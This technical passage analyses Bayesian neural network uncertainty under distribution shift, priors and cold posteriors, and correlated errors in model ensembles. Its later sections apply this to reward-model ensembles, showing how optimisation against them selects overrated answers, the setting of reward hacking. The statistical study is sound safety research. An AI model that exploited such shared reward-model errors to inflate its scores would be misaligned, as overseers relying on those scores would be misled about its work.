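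By the same argument, Bayesian averaging should also do poorly with very small training sets, because some combinations of inputs will be constant by chance. With 50 training digits, the MAP solution classified 66.4% of ordinary test digits correctly, and the Bayesian average 53.4%. With 1,000, both were right on about 90%.

### Why the noise cancels in a linear model

In the two-input model, the free weight widened the uncertainty but did not change the prediction. Its prior has mean zero, so the average of $w_2x_2$ over the samples is zero for any $x_2$. Izmailov and colleagues show that the averaged prediction of Bayesian linear regression equals the MAP prediction, so the two are equally accurate under covariate shift. Averaging makes a linear classifier with two classes less confident but does not change its answers.

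Suppose instead that the output passes through a ReLU unit, so that the model predicts $\max(0,\, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. Plenty of data have fixed $w_1$ at 2. The input $x_2$ is a corner pixel that has no bearing on the answer and was always zero in training, so $w_2$ keeps its prior with standard deviation 1. At $(1, 30)$, the right answer is 2, and the MAP solution gives 2. Across the posterior samples, the sum inside the unit has mean 2 and standard deviation 30. The unit outputs zero in the 47% of samples where the sum is negative, but in the others the sum is positive and often large, so the averaged prediction is about 13.

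The linear model's positive and negative errors cancelled, but the ReLU unit cuts off the negative ones. The error also grows as the corruption gets stronger. At $x_2 = 3$, the averaged prediction is only about 2.5.

For classifiers, Izmailov and colleagues prove a related result. If the other weights are bounded, once a formerly constant pixel becomes bright enough, the class predicted by each network in the average depends on that network's sampled weights and not on the rest of the image, unless its random weights produce a near tie.

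### Why the cheaper methods avoid the damage

A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP solutions, and weight decay has pulled the free weights of each one towards zero. Free weights are usually small even without weight decay, because they stay at their starting values, which engineers normally make small. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks without weight decay and found that smaller starting weights made them more robust to most corruptions. An ensemble with widely spread starting weights, such as the one that matched the exact posterior in the two-input model, would have the same problem as exact sampling.

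Monte Carlo dropout also starts from a network close to the MAP solution. If the whole network ignores a direction, so does the subnetwork left after dropout switches off some units. A last-layer Laplace approximation should behave the same way, since its features come from the MAP network's earlier layers. SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights visited late in training, has very little variance in the free directions because weight decay has already shrunk the weights along them.

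Mean-field variational inference avoids only part of this problem. For a single dead pixel, it matches the exact posterior and fails in the same way. When a free direction combines several weights, it underestimates the uncertainty, as it did when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal. This underestimate helps accuracy on corrupted images, and under Gaussian noise the method's accuracy falls between those of the other two. A variational method with a full covariance matrix would match the posterior in these directions and lose this benefit.

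All the methods that do well here are therefore confident in directions about which they have no information. The members of an ensemble with weight decay agree almost exactly, however far an input moves in such a direction. This does no harm on corrupted images, because the new pixel values are irrelevant to the label. But in the original two-input model the unseen input did matter, and the ensemble with weight decay was certain of a wrong answer. We can't learn from a benchmark made only of harmless changes which of these situations a method will meet in use.

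### Where the fault lies

Imperfect sampling could have affected the size of the gap on pixelated images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* checked its runs with $\hat R$, a statistic that compares the variation between separate runs with the variation within each and is near 1 when the runs look alike. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1, but some individual weights had very large values. The runs thus agreed on most predictions without exploring all the same weights, and they may have spent too much time among solutions that generalise badly. Sampling error does not remove the mechanism, however, because Izmailov and colleagues derived it for the exact posterior. The sampled digit weights also followed the prior in the free directions, as exact sampling requires.

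The prior is a better candidate, although the MAP solution uses the same one. In directions the training data don't constrain, the MAP solution depends only on the prior's peak, which is at zero, while averaging depends on its whole width. On corrupted images the peak is in the right place but the width is far too large. An independent normal prior assumes that a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one and that the effects of neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Hardly anyone believes such priors, but people use them because they are easy to write down and sample from.

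If the true weights did come from the prior, the averaged prediction would be the best available on average, including the 13 in the ReLU example. The error therefore doesn't come from Bayes' rule or the averaging formula. But they make accuracy depend on the choice of prior, which hardly matters on ordinary test data and which those data can't correct. The usual explanation for bad Bayesian predictions is that the model class contains no good solution and the posterior concentrates on a bad one. Here the class contains a good solution, the MAP solution, and the posterior doesn't concentrate at all.

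Izmailov and colleagues tried priors of several shapes, including heavy-tailed ones that allow a few large weights, but none consistently matched the MAP solution. All of these priors treated every input direction alike.

### Priors that follow the data

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that is narrow where the training inputs do not vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first-layer weights get the prior

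$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the variance of the prior is just $\epsilon$. They call it EmpCov, for empirical covariance. It uses the training inputs but not their labels, and for convolutional layers it uses the covariance of the patches.

With this prior, the fully connected network on digits and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 became much more robust and were competitive with deep ensembles, especially under domain shift. On CIFAR-10, the network with this prior was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the ensemble's log loss and ECE. For the convolutional network on digits, the prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it helped little under brightness shifts or fog.

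Brightness and fog raise the average pixel value, which shifts the output of a filter in proportion to the sum of its weights. With a second prior that keeps this sum close to zero, the network matched or outperformed the MAP solution on all but two of the digit corruptions. But Izmailov and colleagues designed it after seeing which corruptions hurt performance, and a new corruption could require another prior.

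EmpCov also failed to help when ten pixels encoded the class in training. How much an input varies is only a rough guide to whether it matters, and these misleading pixels varied a lot. They therefore received wide priors, which lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%.

EmpCov has a more basic difficulty, which appears in the two-input model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the prior for $w_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, and exact inference predicts 0 ± 0.03 at $(0, 3)$. The right answer is 3, a hundred standard deviations away. Using this prior means assuming that whatever did not vary in training does not matter. That is a good assumption for noise in the corner of an image, but where it is wrong, the exact posterior becomes as overconfident as the ensemble.

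*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the test input, so the prior can differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Inputs from the new distribution are usually unavailable during training, so the method learns from artificial shifts between subsamples of the training data. It can learn from a pixel that is constant in one subsample and varies in another, but the subsamples provide no information about the effect of a pixel that is constant in all the training data.

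### Cold posteriors

Another response is to sharpen the posterior artificially. A cold posterior raises it to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ approaches zero it concentrates on the MAP solution. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that careful sampling at $T = 1$ gave worse predictions than ordinary training, and that temperatures far below 1 improved them significantly. They questioned the value of more accurate approximations if the true posterior is poor.

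Their comparison used ordinary test data. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* disputed their result on such data, attributing the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both inference methods and priors, and cites work arguing that it depends on the architecture.

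Cooling matters under covariate shift because it narrows the posterior in directions that the training data don't constrain. In those directions the posterior is the prior, and raising a normal distribution with variance $\alpha^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives one with variance $T\alpha^2$. At $T = 0.01$, the random weights on dead pixels therefore shrink tenfold. Izmailov and colleagues found that this temperature improved accuracy on some kinds of noise but hurt performance on digits with added brightness or stripes, and it made no significant difference averaged over all the digit corruptions. On CIFAR-10 it noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Cooling sharpens the posterior in every direction, including those the data already constrain, whereas EmpCov narrows it only in directions in which the inputs do not vary.

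A low temperature can compensate for a bad prior in other ways. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors greatly overestimate label randomness in datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, whose labels are mostly reliable. They show that in Gaussian process regression, any positive temperature gives a valid posterior under some modified prior. Classification has no such exact equivalence. *Priors Matter* (2025) found a clear correlation between lower temperature and better performance in Bayesian Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error. It also treats a poorly chosen prior as a problem to fix, and describes cooling as deliberately underestimating uncertainty.

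*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows cases in which mean-field inference is too uncertain and cooling it to a suitable temperature recovers the exact posterior's predictions. We can reproduce this in the version of the two-input model where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in training. At $(3, 3)$, which fits the training pattern, the exact standard deviation is 0.30 and the mean-field one is 0.42, and a temperature of about 0.5 makes them match. At $(0, 3)$, where the inputs differ, the exact standard deviation is 2.1 but the mean-field one is only 0.30, and the same temperature lowers it further to 0.21.

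## Errors that all ensemble members share

In the original two-input model, every member of an ensemble trained with weight decay predicts 0 at $(0, 3)$, where the right answer is 3. Because the members make the same error, averaging does not reduce it and their disagreement is zero. Real ensembles fall between this case and one where the members' errors are independent. The correlation between members' errors is a rough measure of where an ensemble falls.

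### The variance of the mean

In an earlier example, three reward models scored a bad answer 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. If its true quality is 1, their errors are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, or a shared error of 3.0 plus individual errors of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Averaging the scores cancels the individual errors and leaves the shared error. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the shared error were zero or 30.

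To see how this works on average, take many answers to one prompt and write the error of member $j$ as $e_j = c + u_j$. The shared part $c$ is the same for all members, and the individual parts $u_j$ are independent of $c$ and of one another. Every $e_j$ has variance $s^2$, and any two have correlation $r$. Since two members have only $c$ in common, $c$ must have variance $rs^2$, which leaves $(1-r)s^2$ for each $u_j$. The error of the mean of $J$ members is $c$ plus the average of $J$ independent parts, so its variance is

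$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = rs^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{J} = s^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,r\Big)$$

The disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Both the true quality and $c$ cancel out of it, and only the individual parts remain:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s^2(1-r)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

The two quantities add up to $s^2$. Whatever part of a member's error does not appear as disagreement therefore stays in the mean.

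Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply these formulas to ensembles of reward models and language-model judges. They trace the first one to survey statistics, where it explains why interviewing five people from one household gives less information than interviewing five strangers. It also gives an effective number of members, meaning the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate:

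$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,r}$$

| Correlation $r$ | Members $J$ | Variance of the mean's error | Effective members | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 $s^2$ | 5 | 0.80 $s^2$ |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.68 $s^2$ | 1.5 | 0.32 $s^2$ |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.61 $s^2$ | 1.6 | 0.39 $s^2$ |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.92 $s^2$ | 1.1 | 0.08 $s^2$ |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.90 $s^2$ | 1.1 | 0.10 $s^2$ |

At a correlation of $r = 0.6$, five members are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and 45 more add almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$. Disagreement is also a poor guide to the error of the mean. In the table, as $r$ rises from 0 to 0.9, the error of a five-member mean grows while the disagreement shrinks.

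For a large ensemble, disagreement has the right size when $r = 1/2$, because the variance of the mean's error and the disagreement are then both $s^2/2$. Exact Bayesian inference with a correct prior gives $r = 1/2$ because the true function is distributed like another posterior sample. Each sample's error is the difference between the sample and the truth, which have equal variance, and all samples share the truth, so half of each error's variance is shared. In Young's linear models, where the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the true weights have standard deviation $\tau$, the same reasoning gives $r = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\alpha^2)$. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\tau$, $r$ is 0.99.

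Increasing the multiplier $\beta$ in the uncertainty penalty corrects the scale of the disagreement only if $r$ is the same for all answers. If $r$ were 0.4 for ordinary answers and 0.95 for the kind an optimiser finds, a $\beta$ tuned on the ordinary ones would be far too small for the others.

Disagreement can also be too large, because reward models may add different constants to their scores for a prompt. Afrin and Shihab show that these differences add to the expected disagreement. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does, their disagreement (the variance of the two scores) is 2.25 on every answer.

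### What the scores cannot reveal

It would be convenient to estimate the shared error from the scores themselves. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Write the score that member $j$ gives to answer $y$ as

$$m_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is the member's constant for the prompt and $e_j$ is its error, which averages zero over the answers. Now take any function $h(x,y)$ that also averages zero over the answers. Replace the true quality by $q + h$, and every member's error by $e_j - h$. The two changes cancel, so every score is exactly as before. The differences between members are the same too, but the error of the ensemble mean has changed by $h$. Since $h$ is arbitrary, the same scores are compatible with any shared error at all.

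Suppose five reward models all give high scores to long answers. The same scores could arise because long answers really are better, or because people don't care about length and all five models overrate long answers by the same amount. Any quantity computed from the scores alone is the same in both cases. Examples are the standard deviation, the minimum across members and the output of a network trained to spot suspicious patterns of scores. Adding members that make the same mistake does not help.

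To tell the two worlds apart, we need either outside evidence about quality, such as human labels, or an assumption that rules one of them out. A Bayesian prior, like the one that set the uncertainty about $w_2$ in the two-input model, is such an assumption.

### Noise in the yardstick

Researchers often use a larger model, such as Gao and colleagues' gold model, as a stand-in for true quality $q$ and measure each member's error against it. Afrin and Shihab show that this can create the appearance of shared error. If the stand-in gives $q + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ has variance $v$ and is independent of the members' errors, the measured error of member $j$ is $e_j - \eta$. Because the same $\eta$ enters every member's measured error, it adds $v$ to every measured variance and covariance, and to the measured variance of the mean, but does not change the disagreement among members.

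Suppose five members have errors with variance $s^2 = 1$ and correlation $r = 0.6$, and a researcher measures those errors against a stand-in for the true value whose noise has variance 0.5. The errors then appear to have variance 1.5 and covariance 1.1, a correlation of 0.73, and the variance of their mean appears to be 1.18 instead of 0.68. The researcher would conclude that the ensemble has 1.3 effective members instead of 1.5.

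The result assumes that the stand-in judge's mistakes are unrelated to the members'. A judge trained on similar data may well share some of their mistakes, which would reverse the bias. If the judge's noise were exactly the shared error $c$, the subtraction would remove $c$ from every member's measured error. The correlation would then appear to be zero, and the variance of the mean would appear to be only 0.08.

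Two stand-ins with independent noise solve the problem in principle. If one member's error is measured against the first stand-in and another member's against the second, the covariance between the two measurements contains no noise term, because the two noises are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend stand-ins that work in different ways, such as an exact checker for mathematical answers and a judge model. Two judge models are a weaker choice. The two they tried came from different model families and ranked answers to open-ended prompts in partly opposite orders.

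### Visible and invisible error in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of the error in real ensembles appears as disagreement. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and its loss is the log loss of these predictions. They report it in nats per byte of text. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people don't write predictably, and this minimum is the irreducible loss $E$. If $\bar L$ is the average loss of the members and $L_{\mathrm{ens}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, then

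$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\mathrm{ens}}) + (L_{\mathrm{ens}} - E)$$

The left side is the average member's avoidable loss. The first term on the right is the part that combining the members removes, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the visible part, and the last term is the invisible part that remains. This corresponds to splitting $s^2$ into disagreement and the error of the mean. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine predictions by averaging log probabilities and rescaling, because the visible part then equals the average KL divergence between the combined prediction and the members, which we can compute without knowing which token came next.

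Three 9.7-billion-parameter models from the open Delphi family had an average loss of 0.446 on recent web text. The irreducible loss was 0.334, so about 0.113 was avoidable. After a correction for having only three members, 0.016 of the avoidable loss, or 14%, was visible as disagreement among the models. In the variance formula, that is like a correlation of about 0.86 between the members' errors. For the smallest Delphi models, with 447 million parameters, the visible share was 9%.

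The study covered 72 groups of public models and a set of small character-level language models that the researchers trained themselves. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi groups consist of models trained on the same text from different random seeds. The Qwen groups pair similar-sized models from two generations, so the models in a pair also differ in data and training method. In each family, the invisible part of the loss fell roughly as $N^{-a}$ and the visible part roughly as $N^{-g}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

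| Family | Sizes fitted (parameters) | Invisible exponent $a$ | Visible exponent $g$ | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 to 405 million | 0.285 | 0.200 | 19% (12 to 23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.240 | 0.162 | 17% (10 to 20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.256 | 0.152 | 19% (11 to 23%) |
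| Qwen pairs | 0.5 to 15 billion | 0.276 | 0.118 | 33% (17 to 42%) |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.326 | 0.200 | 20% (11 to 25%) |
| Character-level models | 0.9 to 170 million | 0.170 | 0.082 | 13% (11 to 14%) |

Making a Delphi model ten times larger cuts the part of its avoidable loss that is invisible to an ensemble by 53% and the visible part by 37%. The invisible part falls faster in every model family, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles capture a growing share of the uncertainty as models grow. Even on their projections, most of the avoidable loss of a trillion-parameter model would be invisible to an ensemble. The projections extend far beyond the data. Pythia's exponents come from three model sizes, and including the two smallest sizes lowers its visible exponent from 0.200 to 0.138.

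The conclusion depends most on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. The ranges in the table come from varying it between 0.260 and 0.334, the lowest loss that any tested model achieved. If the irreducible loss were lower, the avoidable loss would be larger and would shrink more slowly as models grew. The trend reverses at an irreducible loss between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family. The fall in disagreement does not depend on the irreducible loss.

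As a check, they replaced the irreducible loss with the predictions of a much larger model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs. The visible share again rose overall with size in every family. But the larger model is only a stand-in for the truth. If it makes some of the same mistakes as the ensemble members, the measurement misses part of the invisible loss, and this matters more as the members approach the larger model in quality. They therefore left out the largest DataDecide models.

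They also used this stand-in to test whether disagreement shows where a model is wrong. At the largest size in each public family, disagreement explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in avoidable loss across tokens, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained between 10% and 27%. Disagreement's advantage was larger than Abe and colleagues' results on image classifiers would suggest, since a single network's uncertainty identified the same images about as well in their experiments. Text may differ because many next words are often acceptable, so high entropy need not mean the model lacks knowledge. For the character-level models, however, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

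The results above are for ordinary web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested four specialised kinds: chess games, folk tunes in letter notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and formal mathematical proofs. Disagreement was higher on these, in some cases several times higher, and still fell roughly as a power of model size. We can't work out from this alone what share of the error shows up as disagreement, because the models' errors are also larger on such text and each kind has its own irreducible loss. A comparison at equal total size is more informative. On ordinary text, most ensembles had a higher loss than a single model with as many parameters as all the members together, but on the specialised texts many ensembles had a lower loss. Combining predictions must therefore have removed a good deal of error there. This is encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, though some of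 the specialised text may have been in the training data, and the test didn't cover inputs chosen by an optimiser.

### Members that share part of their training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so engineers often train one model part of the way and then continue several copies separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost to diversity with their character-level models. They saved copies after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the training and continued each one on the remaining text in a different order. If $f$ is the fraction of training that two members have in common, the share of disagreement they lose, compared with two fully separate models, is approximately

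$$0.857\, f^{\,0.445}$$

Members that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of their disagreement, and members that separate only for the last tenth lose about 82%. The formula describes the measured range but fails at $f = 1$, where the members are identical and can't disagree.

Another method takes even less compute. It freezes the common model and trains only a small set of additional weights, a LoRA adapter, for each member. Pairs of adapters that started from the 62.5% point disagreed only a quarter to half as much as pairs of full copies. Members that separate late disagree less, but the error they share does not shrink, so their disagreement gives less warning of error. This matters for reward models because the members of a reward ensemble usually start from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members with different pretraining seeds work better.

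Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then tried to recover the lost diversity by rewarding a copy for disagreeing with its parent on the training text. Disagreement rose 2.3-fold to 2.7-fold, but the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. The copies made new individual errors and kept the shared ones.

### Disagreement in larger networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement between ensemble members can collapse as models grow. He began with a case in which it must collapse. He divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured the disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers. As the groups grew from one classifier each, which is an ordinary ensemble, to twelve each, the disagreement shrank towards zero and became slightly worse at distinguishing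 house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

Averaging $M$ members divides the variance of their individual errors by $M$ but leaves the variance of their shared error unchanged. If the errors of any two members have correlation $r = 0.6$, the errors of two separate groups of twelve, each averaged, have correlation 0.95. Each group is more accurate than a single network, but disagreement between groups reveals much less of the remaining error than disagreement between single networks does.

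Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts somewhat like an ensemble internally, because each layer sums over many units much as an ensemble averages over members. When he widened the layers in ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement among members fell, both on the digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing and house numbers. In theory, under certain conditions on the starting weights and learning rate, infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent all learn the same function, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement anywhere. In experiments by Foong and colleagues, however, exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network preserved uncertainty between clusters of data.

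Kirsch also recovered disagreement from a single wide network by selecting ten different subsets of its weights. These ten smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained ones. But the selection procedure rewarded differences between the subsets, so the result shows only that a wide network can contain diverse solutions. It does not show that averaging over them caused the collapse, and he acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Despite the collapse, wider networks were slightly better at using uncertainty to separate digits from clothing, because disagreement shrank everywhere but the ordering of inputs by disagreement stayed the same.

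Kirsch's measurements are consistent with those of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, because both found that disagreement falls as networks grow. In the language models, total error fell even faster, so the share of error visible as disagreement rose. In the digit classifiers, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the visible share fell, although accuracy is only a rough measure of error and Kirsch did not compute the share. The results probably differ because language models of the sizes tested still improve markedly with more parameters, whereas even a small network classifies handwritten digits well.

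A reward model could follow either pattern. A larger one may predict preferences better on familiar answers, but it learns from the same limited set of comparisons, so its errors on unfamiliar answers may not shrink. If those errors stay the same while disagreement falls, a penalty with a fixed $\beta$ weakens as the models get larger.

### Mistakes across separately built models

Ensemble members from different companies, with different data and architectures, might make less correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger, compared with 33% and 13% if models picked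 wrong options at random. One pair, a Google model and a Writer model, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. Goel and colleagues (2025), whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that includes the probabilities each model gives to the options.

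This seems to conflict with the growing visible share in language models, but the two studies measured different things. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so the questions it gets wrong are more likely to have one especially plausible wrong option or a wrong answer in the key. A wrong key has the same effect as a noisy proxy for quality, because it makes every model that answers correctly appear to share an error.

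*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number of members directly in a panel of nine language models that judged 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. About half of the errors on these items came from judges finding a contradiction too readily, which suggests a shared bias, but some of the 51 may be mislabeled.

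A majority vote does not remove errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions about the Colombian legal system, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also did worse because it gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

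Kim and colleagues used one of these models in place of ground truth to judge other models' answers. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company. A developer who checks a reward ensemble against a related judge would therefore underestimate the ensemble's shared errors.

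Chen (2026), cited by Afrin and Shihab, proved that even correctly measured pairwise correlations do not determine how often all members fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all items, and any two of them err independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the number of wrong judges is always odd, all three are wrong on a quarter of the items. If it is always even, they are never all wrong. An optimiser that needs only one answer on which every member fails would find one in the first case but not in the second.

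## Inputs chosen by optimising against the ensemble

A search can return badly overrated answers even within the training distribution. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 equally good answers with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 3.2 points too high on average. Unlike blur or a new camera, a search selects the answers whose scores are most overestimated, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Reinforcement learning also causes covariate shift, which makes the errors larger.

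### What a correct posterior would do

With a correct prior, posterior means stay right on average however hard a policy optimises, as in the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues. This is because the search sees only scores, and the scores depend only on the data $D$ and on random draws that have nothing to do with quality. Learning which answer $x^*$ the search chose therefore adds nothing to what $D$ already implies about its quality $q$:

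$$p\big(q(x^*) \mid D,\ x^*\ \text{selected}\big) = p\big(q(x^*) \mid D\big)$$

Suppose answer quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each raw score is the answer's quality plus an independent error with standard deviation 1. The highest of 1,000 raw scores averages about 4.6, and the answer with that score has an average quality of about 2.3. With the correct prior, the posterior mean is half the raw score, so it also averages about 2.3, and 90% intervals contain the true quality for 90% of selected answers.

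An analyst who wrongly believes that quality has a standard deviation of 3 would multiply each raw score by 0.9 instead of 0.5. Her 90% intervals would still contain the true quality of about 91% of all answers, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal the mistake. But she would estimate the quality of the selected answer at 4.1 instead of 2.3, and her intervals would contain the true quality of only about 35% of selected answers. So when a method fails at inputs that a search chose using only the method's scores, the cause is a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or a poor approximation to the posterior.

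### A bound on the selected error

Ensembles do not come with a correct prior, so we need to know how large the selected error can get. Draw $n$ answers to one prompt, let $\bar e_k$ be the error of the ensemble's mean score on answer $k$, and assume these errors average zero. Afrin and Shihab also assume light tails, meaning that for some $v$ and every $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \bar e_k}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

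A normal distribution with variance $v$ satisfies this exactly. The largest error then obeys

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k \bar e_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_k \bar e_k}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \bar e_k}\big] \;\le\; n\,e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of $n$ positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

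$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \le \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error, so the bound applies to it too. Afrin and Shihab show that, on average, the selected answer's quality is at most twice this amount below the best candidate's. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

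An ensemble affects the bound only through $v$, the variance of the error in the ensemble mean, which depends on the correlation between members. If each member's error has variance 1, the bound takes these values.

| Ensemble | $v$ | Best of 16 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 2.35 | 3.72 |
| Five members, correlation 0.9 | 0.92 | 2.26 | 3.57 |
| Five members, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.94 | 3.07 |
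| Five independent members | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.67 |

Going from 5 to 50 members at a correlation of 0.6 lowers the last figure only from 3.07 to 2.90.

The bound is somewhat loose. For 1,024 equally good answers with normal errors and $v = 0.68$, the expected overstatement is about 2.7 instead of 3.07. When the answers differ in quality, the overstatement is smaller because the winner's score is partly due to its quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of this case, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The overstatement does grow with $n$, however. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) prove a lower bound for some cases with independent normal errors, which is about twice the standard deviation of the error for 1,000 candidates.

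Light tails are a strong assumption. Suppose the ensemble scores 999 in 1,000 answers exactly right and overrates the rest by 26 points. The variance of the error is again about 0.68, but 1,024 answers will include at least one overrated answer 64% of the time, so the expected largest error is about 17, more than five times the bound. A developer who measured the variance on 200 random answers would find no error 82% of the time. Afrin and Shihab warn that with heavy tails a bound based on the measured variance can be "severely optimistic".

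The bound also assumes that all the answers come from the fixed distribution over which $v$ describes the errors. Best-of-n satisfies this assumption because it doesn't change the policy. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that the errors still average zero and have light tails given everything the search has seen. They acknowledge that repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy to answers that the ensemble overrates on average.

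### When the uncertainty penalty adds only noise

An uncertainty penalty should lower the scores of overrated answers, but whether it does depends on how the ensemble members' errors vary from one answer to the next.

Suppose the errors follow the shared-plus-individual model from the previous section, with normal distributions and the same variances for every answer. The standard deviation across members depends only on how far the individual parts are from their average, while the error of the mean depends only on that average and the shared part. Because the individual parts are independent and normal with equal variances, their average and standard deviation are independent, and the shared part is independent of both. The standard deviation therefore contains no information about the error of the mean, and an overrated answer is no more or less likely to have a large spread than any other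 answer.

The penalty then only adds noise to the ranking. With five members, unit error variance and a correlation of 0.6, the spread has a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.19 across answers. Subtracting the spread once ($\beta = 1$) raises the error variance from 0.68 to 0.72. With $\beta = 3$ the variance rises to 1.02, slightly more than a single model's, so the penalty cancels the whole benefit of averaging.

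The penalty helps if the size of the error varies between answers and the spread varies with it. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a true score of 0, and the errors in their mean scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 for 900 ordinary answers and 3 for 100 strange ones. The highest mean score will almost certainly belong to a strange answer and be about 7.5 points too high. If the spread among members equals these standard deviations, a penalty with $\beta = 3$ lowers the top strange score to about −1.5 and the top ordinary score to about 0.1, so an ordinary answer usually has the highest score.

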